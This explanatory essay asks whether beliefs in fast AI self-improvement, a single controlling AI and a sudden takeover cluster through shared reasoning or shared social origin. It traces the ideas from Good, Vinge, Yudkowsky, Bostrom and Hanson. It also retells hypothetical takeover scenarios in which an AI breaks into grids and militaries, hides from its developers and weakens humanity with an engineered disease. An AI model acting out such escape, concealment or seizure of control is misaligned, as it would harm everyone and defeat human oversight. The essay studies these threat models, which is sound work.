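# Why Beliefs About Fast AI Takeover Come Together: Shared Reasoning or Shared Social Origin

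## The three beliefs and the possible causes of their correlation

One forecast of how artificial intelligence could escape human control goes back to the 1960s and took its familiar form in the 2000s. In this forecast, an AI system learns to improve its own design, and its abilities rise sharply within days or months. It then takes control of the world in a single move, before anyone can respond, and makes the decisions from then on. The forecast combines the beliefs that AI abilities will rise quickly, that only one power will remain at the end, and that it will take control in a single move. Many people who hold one of these three beliefs hold all of them.

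Only a handful of people wrote the founding texts on fast AI takeover, chiefly the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI safety community, a network of forums, institutes, funders and meetings, later grew up around the subject. It overlaps with the rationalist movement (people who try to reason better, many of them on the web forum LessWrong) and with effective altruism (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers). The correlation has two obvious explanations. The beliefs may follow from one way of thinking about intelligence, so that anyone who thinks that way tends to arrive at all three. Or people may have picked up the three together from the same authors and friends. Which explanation is right matters a good deal when deciding how much weight to give the agreement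 among many forecasters.

### Foom, singleton and decisive strike

Suppose a company has an AI system about as good at AI research as its own engineers, and has it develop a successor. The successor is better at research, so the next round goes faster. Six weeks later the system is better than every human team at programming, engineering and persuasion, and the company has noticed only part of this. One night the system breaks into the computers that run the power grids, banks and armed forces of the major states and disables whatever could stop it. By morning no government can carry out a decision that the system opposes.

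The six weeks are the *foom*, a very fast rise in an AI's abilities, over days to months, that the AI drives by improving itself. The word, which is not an acronym, became common through a 2008 online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted the idea. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Good proposed the mechanism, which the research institute Forethought lays out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at intellectual tasks can design a better machine, which can then design a better one still.

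Such a loop can also be very weak. Katja Grace (2014) gives an example in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. Foom needs a far stronger loop, beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system itself does most of the work of improving it.

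One of the three beliefs is that the outcome will be a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005, *What is a Singleton?*) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. In the AI version, that agency is one AI system.

A *decisive strike* is a sudden move by which an AI takes control before anyone can respond. Bostrom's better-known term, decisive strategic advantage, means only the ability to achieve complete world domination, which an agent can have without using. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States was in roughly that position with its first atomic bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. According to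 Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many of the constraints that keep humans from using such an advantage, such as a reluctance to risk everything on even odds, may not apply to an AI.

A person can believe one of these and doubt the other two. Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not, partly because of the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to states to international bodies. A democratic world republic would count as a singleton in his sense. An AI could also become a singleton slowly, without a foom or a strike, if governments spent forty years handing it one ministry after another. There could also be a foom without a singleton, if three companies' systems went through the same six-week foom within days of one another and kept each other in check.

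The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a takeover could happen without foom. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the leading state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead would be between four months and three years, and a project that hoards its own discoveries while using everyone else's might get that far ahead. He put the chance that one project or AI would be *able* to take over at 30% or more. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that a key step in the argument had an important flaw. This weakens the case for his estimate, but a person can still believe in a takeover without foom without contradiction,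 which is all that separability requires.

The beliefs in a strike and in a singleton are the hardest pair to separate. An AI that has just taken control of the whole world is a singleton for at least that moment, even if it then splits into copies that conflict with each other. Some of the correlation therefore follows logically from what the beliefs mean.

Some of the correlation may come from how people define the terms. *AI Takeoff*, another of LessWrong's reference pages, defines takeoff as ending in a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization, and lists "foom" as a casual name for it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique, also includes takeover in the definition of foom, in which the AI explodes in intelligence and then dismantles humanity. A survey of people who use these definitions would find a perfect correlation between expecting foom and expecting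 takeover, because takeover is already part of what they mean by foom.

### Shared view, shared source, filter

When one person holds all three beliefs, we call them the *cluster*. Apart from logic and vocabulary, there are three simple possible explanations for it.

The **shared view** explanation attributes the correlation to a belief that intelligence is a single, powerful, general problem-solving ability that can be improved and readily converted into power over the world. This view gives a person a reason to hold each of the three beliefs, so someone who gives it up loses all three reasons.

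In the **shared source** explanation, people hold the three beliefs together because they got them from the same person or group. A student might read one book or join one forum and adopt all three, as someone might pick up a diet, political views and a taste in music from new friends.

In the **filter** explanation, the three beliefs correlate without a common cause. People form them separately, but those who hold only some of them, such as people who accept foom but reject the strike, lose interest in the subject or find no work in it, so surveys miss them. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who remains in a sample rather than from any change in people's beliefs.

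These explanations can be true together. Bostrom's readers might take the unified view from him and then work out the rest for themselves. A shared source would then explain the first step, and a shared view would explain the second.

Political scientists have long studied a version of the same puzzle. Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, asked why an American who opposed expanding Social Security would probably also oppose federal aid to education and steeply progressive income tax. He called the tie between such opinions "constraint". Coppock and Green (2022) still place the essay at the forefront of research on public opinion.

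Some constraint is logical. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance. But Converse thought that logic explained less of it than social life did. People in the same position in society have the same interests and information, so they end up with the same opinions, and arguments for why those opinions belong together get attached to them. He compared this to a spurious correlation, in which two things go together only because a third causes both. He also argued that very few people ever assemble a belief system. Everyone else receives the beliefs as a package that looks like a natural whole, and can easily learn *what goes with what* without learning *why*. He illustrated this with the Shakers, a religious sect that practised plain dress, celibacy and withdrawal from the world. The Shakers loved machinery and built a prototype washing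 machine, although a visitor who knew the Amish would expect them to abhor it.

Converse's conclusion does not automatically apply to people who forecast AI. He was contrasting ordinary voters with politicians and activists, and he expected people who think about a subject constantly to hold more consistent views on it. He cited an experiment in which McGuire scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody pointed out the connections, but the students' answers to the same questions a week later were measurably more consistent. Arguing about AI takeover every week on a forum should have a similar effect. We should therefore expect consistent opinions inside the AI safety community whether the beliefs come from a shared underlying view or a shared social source.

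### Believing on someone's word

The shared source story depends on *deference*, which means believing something because another person believes it, without relying on that person's reasons. Everyone does this, and usually they should. A commenter on the forum post *Independent impressions* gives the example of a doctor prescribing something for a minor ailment, where checking the reasoning is hardly worth the patient's time.

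Suppose a woman with a sore knee reads a little and puts the chance of torn cartilage at 20%. Two doctors then examine her and both say it is torn, so she moves to 80%. The 20% is her *independent impression*, which is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, ignoring who else believes it. The 80% is her *all-things-considered belief*, which also takes other people's opinions into account. One doctor then explains that a knee that locks when it bends usually has a loose piece of cartilage in the joint. She understands the explanation and finds that her knee does lock. Her independent impression now rises too, because she can see the reason for the diagnosis without relying on the doctor's authority.

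She should act on the 80%. But if she tells a friend "80%", and the friend counts her as a third opinion beside the two doctors, the friend has counted the doctors' judgement twice. In a long enough chain of such people, each following the last, nobody adds any information (an information cascade). The post therefore recommends tracking both figures and making clear which one is being shared. Another commenter doubts that anyone can keep them separate for long. If that is right, a survey that asks forecasters for their independent impressions will get answers that already include some deference.

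### Why the correlation cannot decide

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 30% have some trait. Each of the three beliefs is held by 90% of the people with the trait and 10% of those without it. Within each group the beliefs are independent, so knowing that a member expects foom doesn't help predict whether she expects a singleton.

The share of people who hold any one belief is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The share who hold all three is 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³, or about 0.22. If the beliefs were unrelated, it would be 0.34³, or about 0.04.

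| | Hold all three | Hold one or two | Hold none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people with the trait | 2,187 | 810 | 3 |
| 7,000 people without it | 7 | 1,890 | 5,103 |
| All 10,000 | 2,194 | 2,700 | 5,106 |
| All 10,000, if the beliefs were unrelated | 393 | 6,732 | 2,875 |

The beliefs cluster strongly. Of the people who expect foom, 74% also expect a singleton, compared with 34% of people in general. But the table doesn't specify the trait behind this pattern. The trait could be accepting the unified view, which would make the cluster a result of shared reasoning, or belonging to the AI safety community, which would make it a result of social transmission. The figures would be the same in either case.

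The beliefs can also become correlated through differences in who stays in the field. In the bottom row, the three beliefs are independent. Suppose all 393 people who hold all three stay, 32% of those who hold none stay as critics, and 7% of those with a mixed view stay. A survey of the 1,784 who remain would find that 34% hold each belief and 22% hold all three, the same as before, even though nobody reasoned from one belief to another or copied anyone.

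Better evidence would come from outsiders who accept the unified view and community members who reject it. If the view causes the beliefs, about 90% of those outsiders should hold each belief, compared with about 10% of the dissenting members. If membership causes them, the rates should be reversed. Such people may be scarce. An outsider may also have got the view from a community author's book, so it matters when they formed their beliefs. Someone who held the three beliefs before reading any of the founding texts is far more informative than someone who adopted them afterwards.

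Changes of mind can help distinguish shared reasoning from a shared source. Converse asked both whether one opinion predicts another and whether a change in one *forces* a change in the other, which he called the dynamic case. The AI researcher Paul Christiano offers a possible test. In the *Superintelligence 7* discussion, he agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could well give somebody a decisive strategic advantage, and saw little reason to think AI exceptional without such change. If new evidence made foom seem more likely to someone who reasons this way, his estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage should rise too. If the beliefs come from a shared source, followers change their minds when the author they trust does, with or without a new argument.

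Interviewers can also ask people why the beliefs go together, though a clever person can memorize the explanation along with the beliefs. To detect a selection effect, a researcher needs to study the people who left the group or, better, identify people before any of them has a view and follow them all.

None of this would show whether an AI will foom. Rejecting a claim merely because of where people got it is the genetic fallacy. For example, a child who believes that the earth goes round the sun because her teacher said so is right. Working everything out independently doesn't guarantee a true belief either.

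The value of testimony does depend partly on its origin. Suppose a hundred people tell a driver that a bridge is unsafe. If each of them inspected it, he should turn round. If only one inspected it and the other ninety-nine heard it from him, the driver has something closer to one report. The group's *effective number*, the count of fully independent forecasters who would carry as much information, is then near one. He may still have good reason to turn round, because the inspector may have photographs of the cracks, and their value as evidence doesn't depend on how many people repeated the story. The same discount applies when a hundred people say the bridge is safe, since they may also have heard it from one person.

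## The case that one view of intelligence produces all three beliefs

People who hold the cluster can point to an argument that starts with claims about intelligence and ends with an AI in charge of the world. Its longest technical version is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report Yudkowsky wrote five years after his debate with Hanson. He went back to I. J. Good's prediction that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, and asked what would make it true. His answer depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is his term for how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

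Each step of the argument also needs a premise that has little to do with intelligence, so someone can accept the whole view of intelligence and still reject the conclusion.

### Five claims about intelligence

The unified view begins with the claim that general ability is largely one thing. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means steering the future towards preferred outcomes in many different fields without wasting computation. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could steer outcomes only in chess. On this view, people use the same mental machinery to do physics, price bonds and persuade other people, so a better version of it would be better at all three.

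The next claim is that a modest change in design can greatly increase this ability. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain works, since evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when a larger size is enough. He adds that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement were much harder than the last. Chess programs are a cleaner example. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and did 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Given those ratings, Deep Rybka 3 should take about 95% of the points in a match between them, using a fifth of the computing power.

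An AI can also work on its own design, so if it finds a better way to think, it can immediately use that to look for another. People have never been able to do this. They have used the gains from farming, science and computers to improve nearly everything except their own brains. Evolution didn't work this way either, because *Homo erectus* did not use its intelligence to choose the next mutation.

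The fourth claim is that human ability is not a natural stopping point. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a mind running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. The brain also does not look well designed for what people now do with it. Yudkowsky points out that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He sees no reason why building better minds should get harder just after they match ours.

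Finally, Bostrom claims in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that ability converts into power. He attributes humanity's dominance over other animals to a slightly larger set of mental abilities. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the claim as a separate premise, that a superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on earth, including people.

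This is probably the weakest of the five. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, from the same series of reading-group notes as *Superintelligence 6*, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. He noted that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared without giving any animal control of the planet. Yudkowsky's own example also looks weaker now. In his 2013 scenario, an AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which could do little else, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, but the factories did not follow. Predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a working factory out of proteins, so the scenario could still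 happen, but the first step gave its owner much less power than the scenario suggests.

### From the claims to foom

None of these claims gives a speed. To explain what determines the speed, Yudkowsky describes the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

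The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946, so each round had to wait for the late neutrons. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A foom needs the equivalent of prompt neutrons. An AI that rewrites its software or rents more computers can start the next round at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

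The step to foom therefore needs two extra premises, that returns stay high and that they come quickly. Either can be false. Many problems require searching through so many possibilities that each gain takes far more work than the last. Each time a chess program's computing power is multiplied by the same factor, it can look only a fixed number of moves further ahead. If AI research works like that, self-improvement tapers off, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". He also describes a middle case, "intelligence combustion", in which AIs speed up the whole economy and no single AI contributes more than a small part. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would come to double somewhere between every month and every year.

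His main evidence against the fizzle is the history of human evolution. He argues that if blind selection made steady gains under steady pressure, a mind that applies growing intelligence to the same problem should make accelerating gains. An AI too weak to improve itself much would get stuck, and one above some threshold would take off. Only a narrow range of AIs in between would improve slowly but steadily. He puts the threshold well below Good's machine that surpasses every human at everything. The highest threshold he finds plausible is an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, sped up and run in many copies.

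However, improving brains through natural selection and improving software through research may get harder at very different rates, and Yudkowsky says that they almost certainly do. The fossils give some reason to doubt that minds in general get much harder to improve near the human level, but they can't show how quickly an AI laboratory will run out of good ideas.

### The growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns. Let *I* be an AI's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

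d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*p*

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* measures how much being smarter helps an AI find the next improvement. If *p* is 0, a smarter AI improves no faster than a less capable one. If *p* is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *p* is above 1, doubling ability more than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

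The table shows how long an AI would take to multiply its starting ability, where *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year.

| Exponent *p* | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 18 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1.37 years | 1.80 years | 1.94 years |
| 2 | 0.90 years | 0.99 years | 0.999 years |

All four AIs begin at the same rate. In the bottom row, the first tenfold gain takes almost eleven months, the second takes 33 days and the third takes a little over three days. The formula reaches infinity at exactly one year. A real machine would hit a physical limit first, but that limit might be very high.

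Yudkowsky gives a version of the bottom row based on Moore's Law, the trend of computing power doubling about every 18 months. If the researchers ran on the computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months. This is the *p* = 2 curve stretched over three years. He doesn't trust it as a forecast, partly because he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, but he thinks it contains an important hint.

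A *p* above 1 is neither enough for foom nor necessary. With *p* at 2 and *c* a hundredth as large, the runaway takes a century, and even the tenfold gain from 100 to 1,000 takes eleven months. With *p* at exactly 1 and a doubling every week, growth would never run away in the mathematical sense, but everyone would call it a foom. The exponent may also change along the way, if improvements are easy at one level of ability and very hard at the next. The equation is useful because it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks *p* is well above 1 for a long time and someone who thinks it is 0.5 can agree about everything AI can do today and still expect completely different futures.

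### From foom to a singleton

Suppose two laboratories are on the *p* = 2 curve and one is seven days behind. When the leader's AI reaches 10, the rival's is at 8.4. When the leader's reaches 100, the rival's is at 34, and when the leader's reaches 1,000, the rival's is at about 50, so the seven-day lead has become a twentyfold advantage. If *p* were 1, the leader would stay about 2% ahead throughout.

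Runaway growth can therefore turn a small lead into a huge one. If a takeoff lasts a few weeks, a rival several months behind will not have started its own by the time the first one ends. This is a large part of why people who expect a foom also expect a singleton. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a lead of months may be long enough for one project to stop the others and form a singleton.

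But the equation describes a single growth curve without specifying which AIs follow it. The calculation assumed that each laboratory keeps its improvements to itself. If the laboratories share every improvement on the day they find it, both AIs go from 1 to 1,000 together, with the same *p*, and neither leads. Physical limits can also close the gap. If both AIs have to stop at 1,000 for lack of hardware, the rival gets there a week later, and the leader has had one week to use its advantage.

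A singleton can therefore form only if the leader improves faster than others can copy its improvements. Yudkowsky compares two cases. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because a country that is behind can import knowledge cheaply. Early humans steadily widened their lead over chimpanzees, because none of their genetic improvements could spread to the chimpanzee gene pool. AI could resemble either case. If every system has a different design, an improvement to one may be useless to the others. If designs converge, a company could earn more by selling an improvement to a thousand customers than by keeping it to itself.

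A singleton also requires the leading AI to remain a single agent. A system spread over many data centres might have to split into parts with their own goals, in which case one project would win without putting a single agent in control. Yudkowsky finds this implausible and points to ant colonies and brains, whose parts cooperate well enough. But those parts have a shared genetic interest in cooperating, and an AI's designers, or the AI itself when doing its own design work, would have to provide something equivalent.

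*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, shows how much can happen without this step. It describes AI research that packs a century of technological progress into a few years. The dangers it lists include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, and races to grab resources in space, which require more than one competitor.

Yudkowsky nevertheless expects one AI to pull ahead, and his reason is the best evidence that a single view lies behind the cluster. He says that large returns to self-improvement outweigh much of his uncertainty about everything else. In his extreme example, an AI finds a simple trick and has superintelligence and molecular factories five seconds later. Whether laboratories publish or use similar designs would then hardly matter, because no rival is likely to find the trick in the same five seconds. The more a person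 expects from self-improvement, the less she needs extra premises about copying to get from a belief in a foom to a belief in a singleton.

### From a singleton to a decisive strike

The leader still has to take control suddenly, despite human opposition. Yudkowsky intentionally leaves most of this problem out of his 2013 analysis. He wants to know how fast an AI could improve if nobody deliberately slowed it down, so he assumes it faces ordinary obstacles, such as firewalls on home computers, but no worldwide organization that hunts for self-improving AIs. These assumptions are reasonable for a question about growth. But a decisive strike requires people to be unable to respond, and anyone who infers one from this analysis has assumed away much of the response.

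The argument also needs the premise that defences cannot be ready in time. A fast foom makes this more plausible, because a government cannot pass a law, let alone build a monitoring system, within days of noticing an AI. But a fast foom doesn't rule out defences that people build beforehand. States could track large data centres for years before any AI reaches the threshold, and laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen every order. Believers answer that we cannot list the attacks of something much smarter than ourselves. Yudkowsky compares our position to that of people in the eleventh century, who could not have prepared for twenty-first-century technology. He also admits that this argument is nearly impossible to defeat, and that such arguments should make people uneasy.

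The AI must also have a reason to strike. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue that an intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that nearly all goals are easier to reach with more energy, more matter and fewer people able to interfere. An AI whose goal is to fill space with giant cheesecakes, Yudkowsky's example, has as much use for the planet's resources as one whose goal is a flourishing civilization. An AI might still prefer trade if fighting were risky, but the risk shrinks as its lead grows, so its reason to strike also depends on the size of the returns.

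### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which is close to the 2013 definition. They also argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what goals the systems end up with.

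This argument depends on less of the cluster than the earlier ones did. It doesn't require a foom, because the danger at the end would be the same if AI companies took twenty years to reach superintelligence by ordinary research. It doesn't strictly require a singleton either, since five superintelligences that divided the earth among themselves would leave people no more room than one would. It does require the last of the five claims, that enough ability brings enough power, and something close to a decisive strike, meaning a point after which people can no longer correct their mistakes. That point need not come overnight. In the story that Yudkowsky and Soares tell to illustrate the argument, an AI escapes from its developer, hides, and weakens humanity with an engineered disease well before it becomes superintelligent.

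A reader who learned about AI risk only from this book could therefore expect a takeover without having a firm opinion about foom. If surveys later find many such readers, the three beliefs will have become less correlated because the argument changed.

### Hanson's reply

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson accepted that AI would help to improve AI, but he doubted that one small team could gain much from this before everyone else did. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve those tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

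Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had them. Hanson argued that if a head start in self-improving tools were enough to overtake the world, Engelbart's team should have done it. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users.

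This challenges an early step in the unified view. Hanson thinks ability consists of many separately built tools and a great deal of knowledge. He defended Cyc, a project that had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and agreed with its founder, Douglas Lenat, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If that is right, a clever new architecture doesn't help much, because the AI still has to acquire all that knowledge. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues more generally that innovation is rarely "lumpy" and that most of it consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then.

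Hanson also attacked the step from foom to singleton. He listed several factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead, including leaks of information, shared standards, and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. The form of life now on earth seems to have wiped out every rival, but farming and industry spread their gains much more evenly, and he thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

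Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other factors, including "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor. Engelbart's mouse made his team a little more productive but didn't change their brains, while an AI that improves its own reasoning changes the system that makes the improvements. Another factor was variety of design, since rivals can't easily copy from a machine that works on different principles. He thought factors like these explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

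Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on which past events to compare with AI. Hanson uses the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he notes that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but only these three events raised the overall growth rate greatly, suddenly and for good, so one more new factor probably won't. Yudkowsky uses the start of natural selection and the arrival of human brains, when new kinds of processes began designing things. He complained that everyone has a favourite comparison, and he calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". Hanson answered that he wasn't claiming there was one true analogy, but preferred categories that economists had already tested on real growth to ones invented for the purpose.

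Both arguments rest on small samples, one of three events and the other of two. Hanson's argument is stronger on method, because a new category fitted to two cases can explain almost anything. But his Engelbart example is weaker than it looks. It shows that one set of helpful tools did not lead to runaway improvement, and nobody on Yudkowsky's side had claimed that such tools would. The unified view would lose support if an AI did a large share of its own research and still made only small gains, or gains that its rivals matched within days.

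### Predictions about changes of mind

If the shared view explanation is right, and Hanson persuades a researcher at an AI safety institute that ability is mostly a large stock of separate tools, she should become more doubtful about all three beliefs, even if all her colleagues still hold them. A colleague who cuts off all contact with the institute's members but still accepts the unified view should keep all three.

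The extra premises allow a finer test, because a person can give up one and keep the rest. Which beliefs change should depend on which premise the person gives up.

| What the person comes to believe | Foom | Singleton | Decisive strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability is many separate tools and facts | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Rivals can copy each improvement within hours | Little change | Less likely | Less likely |
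| Governments can have defences ready beforehand | Little change | Slightly less likely | Less likely |

A person who adopted the beliefs as a package might instead defend all three equally when someone shows her that one of the premises is false.

Yudkowsky is a small example of the second row. Developers of open-source chess programs had begun to copy one another's improvements, and their programs got better faster. This and Hanson's argument that AI designs would become more alike moved Yudkowsky "significantly" towards thinking that many AIs might rise together. He still expected very large returns from self-improvement.

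## The case that a few authors and their community passed the beliefs on

An argument can be good even if it isn't why most people accept its conclusion. The first evidence for a shared source is that few people wrote non-fiction about fast AI takeover before 2014, and many of them knew one another.

### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave a talk in Manchester in about 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. He thought that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He imagined many machines improving their thinking by talking to each other, but none that redesigned itself or made a sudden move. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a similar warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. He feared that the "dominance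 of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more efficient, but he didn't describe an intelligence explosion either.

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added the loop in which machines design better machines. The paper includes foom but neither of the other two beliefs. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he mainly worried about whether it would be docile enough to tell people how to control it. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good later suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would mean that people could not stop the machines from taking over. In that version, competition causes the takeover, so nobody needs a runaway lead.

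The combination appeared earlier in novels. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, quickly surpasses human mathematics and takes over the world by threatening to launch missiles. Science fiction readers could have come across something close to the whole cluster of beliefs decades before anyone argued for it.

Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction himself. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a 1993 NASA-sponsored symposium, he quoted Good and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards, so he clearly had something like foom in mind. But he also described computer networks and people linked to computers as possible routes to superhuman intelligence, and he didn't claim that a single AI would end up in charge.

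The idea of a decisive strike has a partly separate origin in nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that build copies of themselves and warned that the first state to have them could quickly create a decisive military force. Eliezer Yudkowsky was following Drexler's forecasts by 1999. In an essay from that time, which Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he wrote that the right information could specify a protein that would build a device, giving people nanotechnology overnight. He expected people to misuse it and hoped that superintelligence would arrive first. In his later takeover scenario, an AI follows the same route from a protein to world-changing machines. He had described that route while he still saw AI as a rescue from the misuse of nanotechnology, and he did not need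 a theory of intelligence to arrive at it.

Yudkowsky came to the subject as a teenager by reading Vinge. In the late 1990s he, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson all wrote to the Extropian mailing list, where people discussed life extension, nanotechnology and thinking machines. Around 2000 Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. His writing from these years describes a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself very fast, and a "Sysop", a benevolent superintelligence that would run all the matter in the solar system as an operating system runs a computer. This seems to be the first non-fiction to combine the three beliefs. The AI improves itself, gains sole control, and does so before anyone could object, though Yudkowsky hoped nobody would want to object.

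The threatening version came a few years later, in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that the first AI to improve itself past a certain point could win everything, and would probably be deadly unless its makers had got its goals right. Bostrom co-edited the book containing the chapter.

Bostrom had been working on the same ideas. In a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence might emerge suddenly and become unstoppably powerful, and he cited Vinge, Drexler and Yudkowsky. He defined the singleton in another paper two years later. *Superintelligence* (2014) then arranged these ideas in three consecutive chapters. The first is about the speed of an intelligence explosion, the second about whether the leading project could form a singleton, and the third about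 how an AI might secretly prepare a takeover and then strike.

| Text | Foom | Singleton | Decisive strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, about 1951 | Fast progress, but no self-redesign | No | No |
| Good, 1965 | Yes | No | No |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | No | No |
| Yudkowsky, about 2001 | Yes | Yes, a benevolent one | Implied |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

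Only a few connected authors passed on this large conclusion. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had read the same people, written to the same mailing list and cited each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had reached the conclusion independently.

The history doesn't show that copying produced the cluster, though. Good and Vinge both expected foom but left out the other two beliefs, so someone had to combine the three. Yudkowsky may have inferred the other two from a sufficiently fast foom, or he may have joined an interest in thinking machines to an interest in nanotechnology. Simple transmission also doesn't easily explain why Hanson, who read the same texts and argued with the same people for years, rejected foom.

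### The community around the texts

From 2006, Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford supported. In 2009, LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's posts there. Technology investors such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute early funding, and the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy later put far larger sums into the field. The community was open about the opposing case. MIRI itself published the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky as a book, with Hanson's side in full.

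Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the network that resulted, which they call an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. To illustrate, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. She got nearly all her knowledge of AI risk, and much of her career, through one set of people.

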